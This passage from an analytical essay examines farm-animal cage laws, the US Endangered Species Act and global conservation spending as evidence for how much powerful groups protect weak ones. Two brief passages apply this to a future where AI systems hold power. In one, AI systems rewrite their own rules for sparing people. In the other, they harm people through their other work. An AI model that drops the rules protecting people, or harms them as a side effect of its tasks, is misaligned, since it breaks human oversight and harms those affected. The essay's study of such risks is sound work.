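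Vet Times' *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row* (2026) reports that the American Veterinary Medical Association sides with the pork producers in supporting the override and considers Proposition 12's requirements unscientific. It argues that vets and farmers need the flexibility to house animals according to each animal's specific needs. The Animal Welfare Institute found no sign that the association had consulted its members, and noted that its letter appeared to be online only on the pork council's website.

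Olson's theory correctly predicts that a concentrated industry will keep coming back after it loses a vote, but it is worse at predicting that the industry will keep losing. The industry keeps losing partly because the law has given some producers an interest in keeping it. Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer, gets about 5 percent more for hogs he sells in California, and told *Fortune* that he could lose that market if the override passes. Grist's *Has the farm bill hit a dead end?* describes a coalition of pasture-based farmers who flew to Washington to lobby against the override.

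Luck has also helped Proposition 12 survive, because the farm bill that would override it has stalled partly over an unrelated dispute. Republicans need 60 votes to pass the bill in the Senate and hold only 53 seats, and Democrats oppose it mainly because of cuts to food aid for poor families. President Trump urged Congress on 19 November to pass the bill before the end of the year, but at the end of the month it had not done so, and Proposition 12 remained in force. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and any bill unfinished by then will have to start again.

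### The European cage ban

The European Union has already banned plain battery cages, under a 1999 directive that gave farmers until 2012 to stop using them. Thirteen member states missed the deadline, and the Commission, the EU's executive, eventually took Italy and Greece to court. Farmers could replace the old cages with "enriched" ones, which have a nest, litter and a perch and give each hen at least 750 square centimetres, of which the usable part is slightly smaller than a sheet of A4 paper.

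A campaign called End the Cage Age also sought to ban these cages, as well as cages for pigs, calves, rabbits, ducks, geese and quail. It used a European citizens' initiative, a petition that the European Commission must answer if at least a million people sign. The petition gathered 1,397,113 signatures, according to the Commission's *End the Cage Age*. In June 2021 the Commission announced that it would propose a law by the end of 2023 to phase out cages for all the animals in the petition.

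The Commission made no proposal. When the organisers asked for a new date, it replied in February 2024 that it still intended to act but needed more preparation and consultation, especially with farmers. The organisers sued, and they also asked for the Commission's file on the initiative after reports of agribusiness lobbying, according to Apelblat (2026), in *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'*.

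The organisers won most of their case on 25 November 2026, though the court refused them access to the file. The General Court of the European Union's *European citizens’ initiative ‘End the Cage Age’* (2026) explains that the Commission broke EU law by letting its first timeline lapse without setting another. Campaigners called the ruling historic, but it requires only a timetable, not a ban, and applies only while the Commission still intends to act. UA.News' *EU court finds European Commission inactive on cage ban*, relaying *Politico*, notes that the court set no deadline and that the Commission could escape the duty by formally withdrawing its promise. Compassion in World Farming, which led the case, said the Commission had confirmed in writing that it would not withdraw it.

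By then the Commission had promised, in its livestock strategy of July 2026, a proposal on hens and broilers (chickens raised for meat) by the end of the year and one on pigs by mid-2027. Animal Law Europe's *What does the 'Livestock' Strategy really mean for animals?* points out that the strategy had no plan for calves, rabbits, geese, ducks or quail. These animals may come last because they attract less attention than hens and pigs. The size of the industries does not explain it, since most of them are small.

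FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* describes a leaked draft of the EU law on hens, which the European Commission planned to present on 9 December 2026. New or refurbished buildings would have to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect, but existing cages could stay for 12 years, perhaps until 2040. In 2025, enriched cages held about 135 million hens, or 34.5 percent of the EU's flock. The United Kingdom has proposed phasing out enriched cages by 2032.

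Some of the draft's other measures would change less than they appear to. The Austrian campaign group VGT (2026) says a cage ban does little for broilers, because European farmers do not keep them in cages. Their main problems are crowding and breeding for very fast growth. The draft would also end the routine killing of male chicks, about 330 million a year, except when the chicks become food for other captive animals. VGT says that under a similar exception in Austria, most male chicks are still killed just after hatching.

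The delay is striking because the costs are small. The draft puts the extra production cost at about 0.3 euro cents an egg, including 0.1 cent for sparing male chicks, and the rise in shop prices at about 0.53 percent. A person who eats 300 eggs a year would pay less than one euro more. For a farm with 100,000 caged hens that lay 266 eggs each, the 0.2 cents for ending cages comes to about €53,000 a year, and the farm has to borrow for new barns before it can sell any cage-free eggs. Mediafax's *Sfârșitul creșterii animalelor în cuști* reports that Copa-Cogeca, the European farmers' lobby, complained in July that the strategy had no credible plan to fund this. The egg industry has asked for a 15-year transition.

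Olson's example of the hen-welfare law fits these numbers well. But no strong opponent has persuaded the Commission to abandon the idea. Agence Europe's *Broad public support for end of cages in EU* reports that a large majority supported phasing out cages in a late 2025 public consultation, which drew about 190,000 contributions. Respondents chose to take part, so the result is weak evidence of what Europeans in general think. Still, the Commission seems to have found it easiest to agree with the petition and postpone the change. The promise went five years without a law, as Greenblatt's worry about tiny priorities would suggest, even though only a small minority would benefit from delay.

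### Company pledges

Campaigners also went to companies directly. Around 2015 and 2016, hundreds of American restaurants, food manufacturers and supermarkets promised to use or sell only cage-free eggs, usually by 2025. McDonald's reached its target in the United States about two years early. Walmart, the country's largest grocer, missed its own target by a wide margin. It had made its pledge conditional on supply, price and customer demand, and most of its customers kept buying cheaper eggs.

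The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of groups that negotiate such pledges, reports that companies have fulfilled about nine in ten of those whose deadlines have passed. This figure counts every company equally, whether it is a small hotel chain or a supermarket. The cage-free share of the national flock is a better measure. About 40 percent of American hens were cage-free at the end of 2024, far more than a decade earlier but well short of the roughly two-thirds that full compliance would have required. Part of that increase came from state sales bans rather than the pledges.

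Restaurants had an advantage over grocers because their diners don't choose between caged and cage-free eggs. The company decides once for everyone, much as a law does, and the eggs are a small part of the price of a breakfast sandwich. A grocer that stocks both kinds leaves the choice to each shopper, and its sales are roughly what earlier sales figures would predict.

### How the number of animals changed

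The measures that passed in California and Massachusetts changed how farms keep animals but did not limit how many animals people may raise or eat. Higher prices may have reduced consumption a little, but the worldwide total kept rising. By Faunalytics' count, it grew by 1.85 percent in 2024, while the human population grew by 0.87 percent.

That one year's growth was about 1.6 billion animals, nearly twelve times the number of hens in European cages. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because a laying hen lives for more than a year and most of the additional animals were probably chickens that lived only weeks. If they lived for six weeks each, the growth added about 180 million animals to the number alive on any given day, which is still more than the 135 million hens that the European ban would release from cages by 2040.

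## Endangered species law in the United States: how a strong rule is applied

Rare wild animals in the United States have much stronger legal protection than hens or pigs. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids federal agencies to do anything likely to wipe out a protected species, and the original ban had no exception for projects that people badly wanted. The Senate passed its version by 92 votes to none, and the House approved the final text by 355 to 4. Many members of Congress seem to have been thinking of eagles, bears and whales, and few expected the law to stop a dam for the sake of a fish.

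The public concern behind the Act is probably about as weak as the surveys suggest. Congress turned that concern into a nearly absolute rule, so the Act's history shows how much protection a firm rule can add to a weak preference.

### How the Act works

A species gets protection only once the government lists it. The Fish and Wildlife Service handles land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service handles most marine ones. They list a species as endangered if it is in danger of extinction in all or a significant part of its range, and as threatened if it is likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future. Clams can qualify as well as panthers, and Congress excluded only insect pests that pose an overwhelming risk to people. Officials must decide solely on the scientific evidence, without considering what the listing would cost. Anyone can petition for a listing,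 and the law gives officials about two years to finish the process.

Nobody, including a private landowner, may "take" a listed animal. The statute defines "take" as to "harass, harm, pursue, hunt, shoot, wound, kill, trap ..." an animal, or to try to do so. National Law Review's *FWS, NMFS Rescind Longstanding ‘Harm’ Regulatory Definition* (2026) explains that violators risk fines and prison, and that private citizens can sue them without waiting for the government. A landowner whose project would kill listed animals as a side effect can apply for a permit, but must submit a conservation plan with the application.

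Federal agencies must also consult the wildlife services before they build, fund or license anything that may affect a listed species. Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) describes the steps. If harm is likely, the service writes a biological opinion on whether the project would jeopardise the species' survival. If it would, the service looks for changes to the project that would avoid this. An agency that rejects the changes cannot legally go ahead unless it gets an exemption.

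In practice the services almost never stop a project. *Data Contradict Common Perceptions About a Controversial Provision of the US Endangered Species Act* (Malcom and Li, 2015) examined more than 88,000 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded between 2008 and 2015, and found none in which a finding of jeopardy had stopped a project or forced extensive changes. The rule may still have had a large effect, because agencies that expect a consultation can move a road or drop a bad site before they apply. The services may also approve projects too easily, and the count cannot distinguish the two explanations.

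### The snail darter and the Tellico Dam

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development corporation, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. In August 1973 David Etnier, a zoologist at the University of Tennessee, found an unfamiliar fish about three inches long on the riverbed. Congress passed the Act four months later. After a law student named Hank Hill and others petitioned the Fish and Wildlife Service, it listed the fish, the snail darter, in 1975. The petitioners then sued to stop the dam, which would have flooded the darter's only known habitat.

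The trial judge agreed that the reservoir would destroy the darter's habitat but declined to halt a project so near completion. An appeals court ordered it halted. In June 1978 the Supreme Court upheld that order by six votes to three in *TVA v. Hill*, although the dam was more than 80 percent complete. According to Mondaq's *God Squad Grants Endangered Species Exemption* (2026), the Court read the Act as requiring the government to halt and reverse extinction "whatever the cost". Congress had continued to fund the dam after the darter was listed as endangered, but the justices refused to treat this funding as a repeal of the rule.

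Within five months Congress amended the Act and created the Endangered Species Committee, which can exempt a project from the ban. Its members are six senior federal officials and a representative of each affected state. People soon called it the God Squad because it can decide whether a species survives. An exemption normally requires at least five votes. The committee must also find, among other things, that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits clearly outweigh those of courses of action that would conserve the species, and that it is of regional or national significance.

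The committee first met in January 1979 and unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. The economist Charles Schultze, one of its members, pointed out that finishing the dam would cost more than the dam was worth, even with 95 percent of the work done. The snail darter was protected at this stage largely because the dam was a bad investment, and the committee might well have granted the exemption if the dam had been a good one.

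Tellico's supporters went back to Congress. In June 1979 Representative John Duncan of Tennessee amended a spending bill to order the Authority to finish the dam regardless of the Act, and the House accepted the amendment in under a minute without debate. The Senate agreed in September by 48 votes to 44. President Carter signed the bill, and the Authority closed the gates in November. A local interest had overridden a national rule, much as Olson's theory would predict, but the ban stayed in place for every other federal project.

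The snail darter did better than its defenders feared. Biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers, and later surveys found more populations, so in 2022 the Fish and Wildlife Service declared the species recovered. In 2025 Thomas Near of Yale and colleagues argued that the snail darter was an eastern population of the stargazing darter and had never been a separate species. If they are right, the most famous case under the Act protected one population of another species, which the public would probably have cared about even less.

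### Later uses of the exemption committee

In the 47 years before 2026, the committee granted two exemptions. The first, on the same day as the Tellico refusal, let a power company finish the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, after the builders agreed to limit their water use and pay for whooping crane habitat downstream. The second came in 1992, when the Bureau of Land Management wanted to sell timber from 44 tracts of Oregon forest where northern spotted owls lived. The committee approved 13 of the sales by five votes to two. An appeals court then ordered an inquiry into whether White House staff had improperly lobbied members, and the Clinton administration withdrew the request, so the sales never went ahead under the exemption.

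Opponents of the Act did not always use the exemption process when they could. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Act (ESA)* (2026) notes that people have often talked of taking California's water disputes to the Endangered Species Committee, which can grant exemptions, but nobody has ever filed an application. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the committee to meet at least every three months to consider requests from energy projects, but it did not meet that year.

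The Endangered Species Committee met on 31 March 2026 to consider all federally regulated oil and gas activity in the part of the Gulf of Mexico open to drilling. On 13 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had sent a letter invoking a clause that nobody had used before, under which the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the defense secretary finds it necessary for national security. The members voted unanimously to grant the exemption. In their order, printed in the Federal Register as *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), they concluded that the usual application and tests do not apply in such a case.

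The animal most at risk is the Rice's whale. The National Marine Fisheries Service estimated in 2022 that 51 were left, and found in its 2025 opinion that drilling could jeopardise the species unless companies took precautions, including steps to stop ships from hitting whales. Under the order, protective measures already in the agencies' own plans will continue. The Congressional Research Service takes this to mean measures that predate the consultation, so the whale may lose some that the consultation added. The Marine Mammal Protection Act, a separate law, still covers the whale.

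Hegseth argued that lawsuits over endangered species threatened to halt production in the Gulf and so weaken the armed forces. But production had not stopped, and the companies had been following the required precautions while they drilled. The finding relied on what a court might order in the future, and Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group, objects in its complaint that the finding gave no evidence of a real conflict between drilling and the species.

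The change in decision rule mattered more for the whale than any change in public feeling. An ordinary exemption needs five committee members to agree after a hearing and formal findings. Under the security clause, the committee must grant the exemption if one official makes the required finding.

The exemption is still in force. According to RTTNews' *Court Dismisses More Challenges To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling* (2026), a federal district court in Washington dismissed three challenges by environmental groups in November 2026 because only appeals courts may review the committee's decisions. The groups can still appeal. Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026) reports that they had earlier withdrawn their petitions in the appeals courts. Oil and gas interests brought the remaining case, which the Fifth Circuit will hear on 6 January 2027. They dispute whether the committee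 can attach protective measures to an exemption, so a ruling for them could leave the whale with less protection than the committee gave it.

### The narrower meaning of "harm"

The exemption covers one industry in one sea. A change to a single word affects private land across the country.

For decades, federal regulations defined "harm" to include destroying habitat if this actually killed or injured animals by preventing them from breeding, feeding or sheltering. A company could therefore break the law by felling a forest where protected birds nested. The Supreme Court upheld the definition 6–3 in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995). The Trump administration proposed deleting the definition in April 2025 and received 357,699 public comments, according to National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Finalize Rescission of “Harm” Definition Under Endangered Species Act* (2026). The deletion took effect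 on 14 September 2026.

On the same day, Brian Nesvik, the director of the Fish and Wildlife Service, sent his staff a directive that goes further. It treats killing as illegal only when somebody means to kill the animal, according to AP's *Killing endangered wildlife is legal if they aren’t the target* (2026). In Nesvik's example, felling a tree full of roosting bats is illegal only if the purpose is to kill or capture them. Experts told AP that a timber company could now log a forest even if it knew that the work would kill protected birds in their nests. This matters because nearly all killing of endangered animals is a by-product of logging, building or fishing.

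The administration's legal argument follows Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent in the 1995 case. Most of the other words in the definition of "take", such as "hunt" and "trap", describe acts aimed at a particular animal, so "harm" should too. The Act also deals with habitat in a separate section, on federal projects. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and the 1995 ruling had relied partly on such deference. The main opposing argument is that Congress created permits in 1982 for killing that is "incidental" to lawful work, such as logging. Those permits would seem unnecessary if accidental killing had never been illegal.

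Federal agencies still have to consult, so the change matters most for private projects that need no federal money or permit. Conservation groups, tribes and the attorneys general of 21 states have sued, according to KMUW's *Conservationists sound the alarm on Trump’s Endangered Species Act changes* (2026). Common Dreams' *'Perpetual Villainy'* describes two attempts in Congress to reverse the rule, one with a Republican sponsor, but Trump could veto either. The rule remains in effect while the lawsuits continue.

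The ban on taking animals now protects them less because the officials who apply it gave one of its words a narrower meaning. No member of Congress voted for this change, and the ban's wording is the same as before.

### Delay before listing

The law bars officials from considering cost when they decide whether to list a species, but they can take a long time to decide. In *Waiting to Be Protected under the Endangered Species Act* (1999), the economist Amy Ando tracked candidate species through the listing process and used public comments to the Fish and Wildlife Service to gauge support and opposition. Opposition lengthened the wait and support shortened it, both substantially. Species that live on valuable land may attract opposition and also take longer to study, so opposition may not have caused all of the extra delay. Still, the result is what we would expect if interest groups that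 could not argue about cost argued about the evidence instead.

Puckett, Kesler and Greenwald (2016) examined 1,338 species listed between 1974 and 2014 and found a median wait of about 12 years, though the law allows only two. Vertebrates were listed faster than insects, snails and plants. Lawsuits and petitions from outside groups have often led to the listing of species whose cases had stalled.

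Many species are nearly gone by the time they get protection. A 1993 study by David Wilcove and colleagues found that the typical animal had a total population of about 1,000 when it was listed, and the typical plant fewer than 120. *Too Few, Too Late* (Eberhard, Wilcove and Dobson, 2022) repeated the analysis for later listings and found no clear improvement, although the wait for protection fell from about nine years in the 2000s to about three in the 2010s. It also found that funding per listed species, adjusted for inflation, had dropped by nearly half since 1985. The study cannot show how many species earlier listing would have saved.

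The Trump administration listed no species between the start of the president's second term in January 2025 and mid-July 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. cancels protections for imperiled animals as critics warn of extinctions* (2026). By comparison, about 60 species were listed under President Biden and more than 20 in Trump's first term. About 30 species, including the monarch butterfly, were waiting for a decision on threatened status.

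The same article describes two other rules from July. Officials now have to analyse economic effects before they designate habitat as critical to a species. Newly listed threatened species no longer get the ban on taking automatically, so officials have to write a separate plan for each one. Jonathan Wood of the Property and Environment Research Center, a Montana institute that favours market approaches to conservation, defends this second change. He argues that landowners had little reason to help a species improve from endangered to threatened under the old rule, because they faced the same restrictions afterwards. This is a fair point, but an agency that has stopped listing species may also be slow to write plans for them.

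### How the money is spread

Congress required officials to ignore a species' appeal when deciding whether to list it, but let them decide how much to spend on each one. In *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation*, Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman (1996) tested what drove both kinds of decision. They compared traits that should matter scientifically, such as how endangered a species is and whether it has close relatives, with traits that give an animal emotional appeal, such as its size and whether it is a mammal or bird. Both sets of traits helped predict which species the government listed. Appeal mattered far more than the scientific traits in spending decisions, and more endangered species tended to get less money.

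Ten species received more than half of the money in the years that Metrick and Weitzman studied. All were mammals or birds, and the bald eagle received the most, though it was already recovering. Surveys about charismatic species show the same preferences. The spending pattern suggests favouritism but doesn't prove it, because a sensible agency might spend less on a species that is almost past saving, and a bear needs more land than a beetle.

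Spending on listed species is also concentrated. According to federal accounts, agencies and states spent about $1.2 billion on them in 2020, and roughly half went to salmon and steelhead trout on the West Coast. More than 200 species got nothing, and the Virginia fringed mountain snail got $100. Plants make up more than half of all listed species but usually receive a few percent of the money.

Much of the money spent on salmon comes from the operators of federal dams on the Columbia River and its tributaries, who have to reduce the damage the dams do to the fish. Salmon also support fisheries, and tribes have treaty rights to catch them. These reasons explain the spending better than appeal does, since few people find salmon as appealing as manatees. So spending was highest where the Act constrained a large project and people had a use for the animal.

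The $1.2 billion comes to a little over $9 per US household for all listed species together, about what households in surveys said they would pay for the striped shiner alone. Either people overstate their concern to interviewers, or the government spends far less on wild species than people would accept, or probably both. The $9 excludes what landowners and builders lose by obeying the Act, which is its largest cost.

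### Cutting the trees before the woodpeckers arrive

Red-cockaded woodpeckers dig their nest holes in living pines, usually more than 60 years old. An owner whose forest held a colony could not cut the nest trees and had to leave a large area around them for the birds to feed in. But the restrictions began only when the birds arrived, so an owner could legally keep the birds away by felling her pines while the trees were still young.

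Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael looked for this behaviour in North Carolina in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003). They used government records on more than a thousand forest plots from 1984 to 1990, and a separate survey of landowners. Owners were more likely to cut their timber, and to cut it at a younger age, when more woodpeckers lived near the plot. Lueck and Michael allowed for differences in timber and in owners, but forests near colonies could differ in ways the study did not measure.

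Other studies had similar results. Daowei Zhang (2004) found that owners who knew or believed that woodpeckers lived within a mile were about 25 percent more likely to cut their trees. List, Margolis and Osgood (2006) found that owners around Tucson, Arizona, developed land about a year sooner when it lay in the proposed habitat of a rare pygmy owl.

These owners may have cared somewhat about woodpeckers. But an owner willing to give up a few hundred dollars for a rare bird could lose many thousands in timber, and the law gave her no way to give only the smaller sum. A strict rule puts the whole cost on whoever owns the habitat, even though the concern behind it comes from many other people who each care a little.

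In 1995 the government began offering landowners in North Carolina "safe harbor" agreements. An owner who improved her forest for woodpeckers would face no new restrictions if more of them moved in. Many owners signed, and in 2024 the Fish and Wildlife Service moved the woodpecker from endangered to threatened, although much of its recovery took place on military bases and other public land. The new reading of "harm" also removes the reason to cut early, because an owner who never has to protect habitat gains nothing by destroying it. But it gives her much less reason to leave the trees standing once the birds arrive.

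### Whether the Act saves species

Greenwald and colleagues (2019), in *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act*, estimated that the Act had prevented about 291 extinctions and found that more than 99 percent of listed species still existed. To make the estimate, they used a standard figure for how likely an endangered species is to die out over a given period to calculate how many listed species would be expected to go extinct, then compared that with the number that did. Greenwald works for the Center for Biological Diversity, which regularly sues to enforce the Act, but anyone can check the method.

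This calculation makes a large effect plausible but doesn't measure it, because the answer depends heavily on the assumed risk. Suppose 1,000 listed species each had a 20 percent chance of extinction without help, and 20 died out. The estimated number saved by the law would be 180. If the true chance was 10 percent, it would be 80. The estimate also includes the effects of everything else that helped these species, such as state parks, private charities and the ban on DDT, a pesticide that had thinned the eggshells of eagles and falcons.

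Critics prefer to count recoveries. Eberhard and colleagues found that only 54 American species had recovered enough to leave the list, about 3 percent of those listed. Defenders reply that a species that took a century to decline will need decades to recover, especially if the government lists it when only a few hundred individuals remain. That explains part of the low count, but not all of it. The Property and Environment Research Center reported in 2023 that the Fish and Wildlife Service's own plans had expected about 300 species to recover by then, and that 13 of those had.

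The two counts are compatible, just as a hospital can keep nearly all of its patients alive but send very few home. The low number of recoveries shows that the Act seldom restores a species to health, but it is weak evidence of whether the species would have died out without the Act.

*The Effectiveness of the US Endangered Species Act* (Ferraro, McIntosh and Ospina, 2007) estimates the effect of listing by matching listed vertebrates with unlisted ones that had been in comparable danger and comparing how their conservation status changed over about a decade. Listed species that received substantial funding tended to improve relative to their matches, but those without it did worse than they would have done unlisted.

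Pre-emptive cutting could explain the harm, since an unfunded listing gives landowners a reason to get rid of a species without providing the means to help it. But matching only accounts for differences that researchers can observe. Officials may have listed species that were in more trouble than the records showed, or funded those with the best prospects. Either would exaggerate the gap between the groups. The study is therefore good evidence that money matters, but weaker evidence that listing alone does harm. It also cannot test Greenwald's claim about extinctions, which are rare and slow, because it covers only vertebrates over one decade.

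### Who has to organise

Without the Act, people who cared about an obscure fish would have to organise against every dam that threatened it, and by Olson's theory they would usually lose. Once the government has listed the fish, the Act shifts the burden to the dam's supporters, who have to win a vote. Until they do, a single citizen with a lawyer can enforce the rule against them in court.

When the cost of obeying is modest, opponents rarely manage this. The Delhi Sands flower-loving fly lives in a few patches of sand dunes in southern California, and very few people care about it. After the Fish and Wildlife Service listed it in 1993, San Bernardino County had to spend several million dollars moving a planned hospital about 250 feet to avoid its habitat. Builders challenged the listing's effects in court and lost. Voters very probably would not have chosen to spend that money on a fly.

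Popularity does little to protect a species from determined opponents. Large majorities of Americans want to keep wolves protected, but ranchers and hunters in the northern Rocky Mountains wanted fewer of them and had the support of senators from both parties. In April 2011 Congress took wolves in Montana, Idaho and parts of three neighbouring states off the endangered species list, through a clause in a spending bill that also barred courts from reviewing the decision. The fly kept its protection, although its opponents had lost some money and some building land.

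The citizens who sued to protect the darter also depended on a court that could order the government to stop. A group holding nearly all power would have no such court above it. If a coalition of AI systems adopted an equally strict rule to spare people, its own members would have to enforce the rule, and they could also rewrite it.

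## Worldwide counts: money, land, populations and extinctions

The Endangered Species Act protects particular animals in one country. Worldwide totals also cover places with no such law, and include the harm people do to wild species while pursuing other aims. They show how much protection people's slight concern has produced in total, though we can't tell from them which decision rule helped or hurt.

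### What the world spends on nature

UNEP's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* estimates that the world spent $220 billion in 2023 on "nature-based solutions", or protecting, restoring or sustainably using ecosystems in ways that also benefit people. Governments paid about 90 percent of it. The total is about 0.2 percent of world economic output, or $27 per person.

Older estimates are lower. OECD's *A comprehensive overview of global biodiversity finance* estimated spending at $78–91 billion a year for 2015 to 2017, or about 0.1 percent of output. The OECD planned to publish a new world estimate in 2026. Deutz and colleagues, in The Nature Conservancy's *Financing Nature* (2020), estimated spending in 2019 at $124–143 billion, or about 0.15 percent. These three studies count different things, so the rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent doesn't show that concern doubled.

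Christiano claims that humanity would devote far more than a millionth of its resources to protecting what weak agents want. A millionth of world output is about $110 million a year. UNEP's total is about 2,000 times that, and even the OECD's is about 1,000 times a millionth of world output in the years it covers.

But Christiano's claim is about what the weak agents themselves want, and most conservation money goes to protecting species and ecosystems, sometimes against the interests of individual animals, as when rangers shoot goats to save an island's seabirds. Farm animals are a stricter test of his claim. Funders estimate that charities worldwide spend a few hundred million dollars a year on them, or two or three millionths of world output. That excludes what farmers and shoppers pay because of welfare laws. Americans alone spend far more on pets, over $150 billion a year according to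 the American Pet Products Association. Many owners try hard to work out what their dog wants, though they also bought it for company.

Christiano's figure of one millionth therefore holds on all these measures. The margin is smallest for farm animals, which people kill in far greater numbers than pets.

### How much of the money serves people

UNEP's breakdown of what governments spent at home suggests that human interests account for much of the total. About $82 billion went to biodiversity and landscape protection, $66 billion to sustainable farming, forestry and fishing, and $30 billion to treating wastewater and reducing pollution. Only the first category is mainly about wildlife, and it comes to about 0.07 percent of world output, or $10 per person.

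Even money that protects a landscape may be spent for people's benefit. The Nature Conservancy describes how New York City avoided building an $8 billion water filtration plant by spending about $1.5 billion on the Catskill Mountains, where its water comes from. The city bought land and paid farmers to keep pesticides and livestock away from streams. Wildlife probably benefited, but the city would have had good reason to do this even if no New Yorker cared about wildlife. Tourists who want to see lions and elephants pay up to $1,000 a night to camp in Botswana's Okavango Delta, so camp owners profit from keeping the animals alive.

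Nobody has measured how much of the $82 billion people would still spend if they got nothing back. Donations are a rough guide to the most selfless part. According to the UK government's *Biodiversity Finance Trends Dashboard 2025* (2025), developing countries received $16.8 billion from developed countries in 2023 specifically for biodiversity. Private philanthropies gave $0.5 billion of this, which is four or five millionths of world output, although that figure excludes what donors spent in rich countries.

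UNEP's regional figures are a weak test of whether concern grows with wealth. North America spent $59 billion, Europe $34 billion and Asia $93 billion. By rough arithmetic, that is about 0.2 percent of output in North America, a little over 0.1 percent in Europe and somewhat more than 0.2 percent in Asia, where people are poorer on average. If people gave a fixed sum regardless of income, North America and Europe would both spend a clearly smaller share than Asia, but only Europe does. However, UNEP estimated these sums by applying the same percentages to each country's budget categories, so the figures could miss real differences in what the money was for.

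### Spending that damages nature

UNEP also estimates that $7.3 trillion went to activities that directly harm nature in 2023, more than $30 for every dollar spent on protection. About $2.4 trillion was government subsidies, and the other $4.9 trillion was private finance.

The private figure is much less reliable. UNEP counted loans, bonds and share issues in industries that a rating tool classes as putting high pressure on ecosystems, and the tool does not account for what a company does to limit the damage. A loan to a power company is also hard to compare with a ranger's salary, because the company has to pay it back. Subsidies make a fairer comparison. Nearly half went to fossil fuels, which harm wildlife mostly through pollution and a warming climate. Subsidies for farming, water and fishing do more direct damage, by encouraging farmers to clear land and drain rivers and by paying for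 fishing boats' fuel. These three came to about $870 billion, four times what the world spent on protection. OECD's *The biodiversity finance landscape and policy context* notes that estimates vary but consistently find that far more money goes to harming nature than to protecting it.

A group can therefore devote a substantial resource share to nature and still leave it worse off. Suppose a county spends $1 million a year restoring 100 hectares of marsh and $10 million a year subsidizing water and diesel for farmers. If the subsidies lead farmers to drain 300 hectares a year, the county has a net loss of 200 hectares a year, even though its voters may sincerely care about marshes. A resource share counts what a group spends on an aim, but not the damage its other spending does to that aim. AI systems could likewise set aside a budget for people and still leave them worse off if the systems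 did nothing to restrain the rest of their own work.

The subsidies also show how quickly a stronger want can override a weaker one. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices in 2022, governments protected households by nearly doubling fossil fuel subsidies, to $1.78 trillion. Few of the people who wanted cheaper heating were thinking about wildlife, but the increase that year was almost four times the world's annual spending on nature.

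In 2022 governments agreed to cut harmful subsidies and other incentives by at least $500 billion a year by 2030, and to raise spending on biodiversity to at least $200 billion a year. Even if they do both, they will spend far less than conservationists say is necessary. Deutz and colleagues estimated that protecting biodiversity properly would take $722–967 billion a year, roughly 1 percent of world output. The Paulson Institute (2025), which co-produced that study, now puts the shortfall at $942 billion a year. If these estimates are roughly right, humanity is willing to spend a fifth of a percent of its income on nature, but has so far declined to spend the 1 percent needed to protect it properly.

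### Where the reserves are

Protected areas covered 17.4 percent of the world's land and 9.8 percent of the sea in August 2026, according to Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas*. Adding places that people manage for other reasons but that still conserve wildlife, such as some military land, brings the totals to 18.5 and 10 percent. Governments had promised to protect 10 percent of the sea by 2020. Mongabay's *10% of the ocean is protected, now just 20% more to go* (2026) reports that they met this target six years late, and that reaching the next one, 30 percent by 2030, would require protecting another area about the size of the Indian Ocean.

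Protecting a sixth of the land is a large win for a weak preference only if people wanted that land for other uses. Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff (2009) examined the reserves of 147 countries in *High and Far: Biases in the Location of Protected Areas* and found that they tend to be on higher and steeper ground, farther from roads and cities, and on land less suitable for farming. Much of this land would have stayed wild without protection.

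In a second study, *Global Protected Area Impacts* (2011), Joppa and Pfaff compared land inside reserves with similar land outside. Reserves reduced the clearing of natural vegetation in three-quarters of the countries. But in about 80 percent of countries the benefit was at most half the estimate from a simple comparison of land inside and outside, because the reserves were in places people were less likely to clear anyway.

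A conservationist with a limited budget should buy cheap land if she can protect more species that way, so a preference for cheap land isn't necessarily a sign of weak concern. But *Bias in Protected-Area Location and Its Effects on Long-Term Aspirations of Biodiversity Conventions* (Venter et al., 2018) found that governments could have protected far more species for the same money. The reserves they added between 2004 and 2014 covered 85 threatened vertebrate species that had lacked protection. If governments had chosen sites for the species that lived there, they could have covered about 2,550 at the same cost. They seem to have chosen places where few farmers would object, as we would expect if concern for other species is weak and prevails only where competing interests are even weaker.

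Legal protection also doesn't guarantee protection in practice. In *One-Third of Global Protected Land Is Under Intense Human Pressure*, Jones and colleagues (2018) combined maps of roads, farms, towns and night-time lights, and found intense pressure on about 6 million square kilometres inside reserves. At sea, *10% of the ocean is now protected* (2026) reports that only 3.3 percent of the ocean is off limits. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) adds that only 1.3 percent lies in protected areas where anyone has assessed and reported how well the management works. Dureuil and colleagues (2018) found commercial trawling in 59 percent of the 727 European marine protected areas they studied, and trawling was on average more intense inside them than outside.

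Governments can also take protection away. *The Uncertain Future of Protected Lands and Waters* (Golden Kroner and colleagues, 2019) counted 3,749 cases between 1892 and 2018 in which governments shrank a reserve, abolished it or loosened its rules. Governments removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Spain, and weakened the rules on another 1.7 million. About 62 percent of the cases involved large-scale mining, logging, dams, farming or similar development. The area that lost protection is small compared with the more than 20 million square kilometres of land protected today, so reserves usually survive once they are created.

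### The weight of wild mammals

Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The Biomass Distribution on Earth*, estimated that livestock make up about 60 percent of the mass of all mammals, people 36 percent and wild mammals only 4 percent. Greenspoon and colleagues (2023) refined the wild figure in *The Global Biomass of Wild Mammals*, using population counts for several hundred species to estimate the rest:

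| Group | Total weight (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Wild land mammals | 20 |
| Wild marine mammals | 40 |
| People | 390 |
| Livestock and other domestic mammals | 630 |

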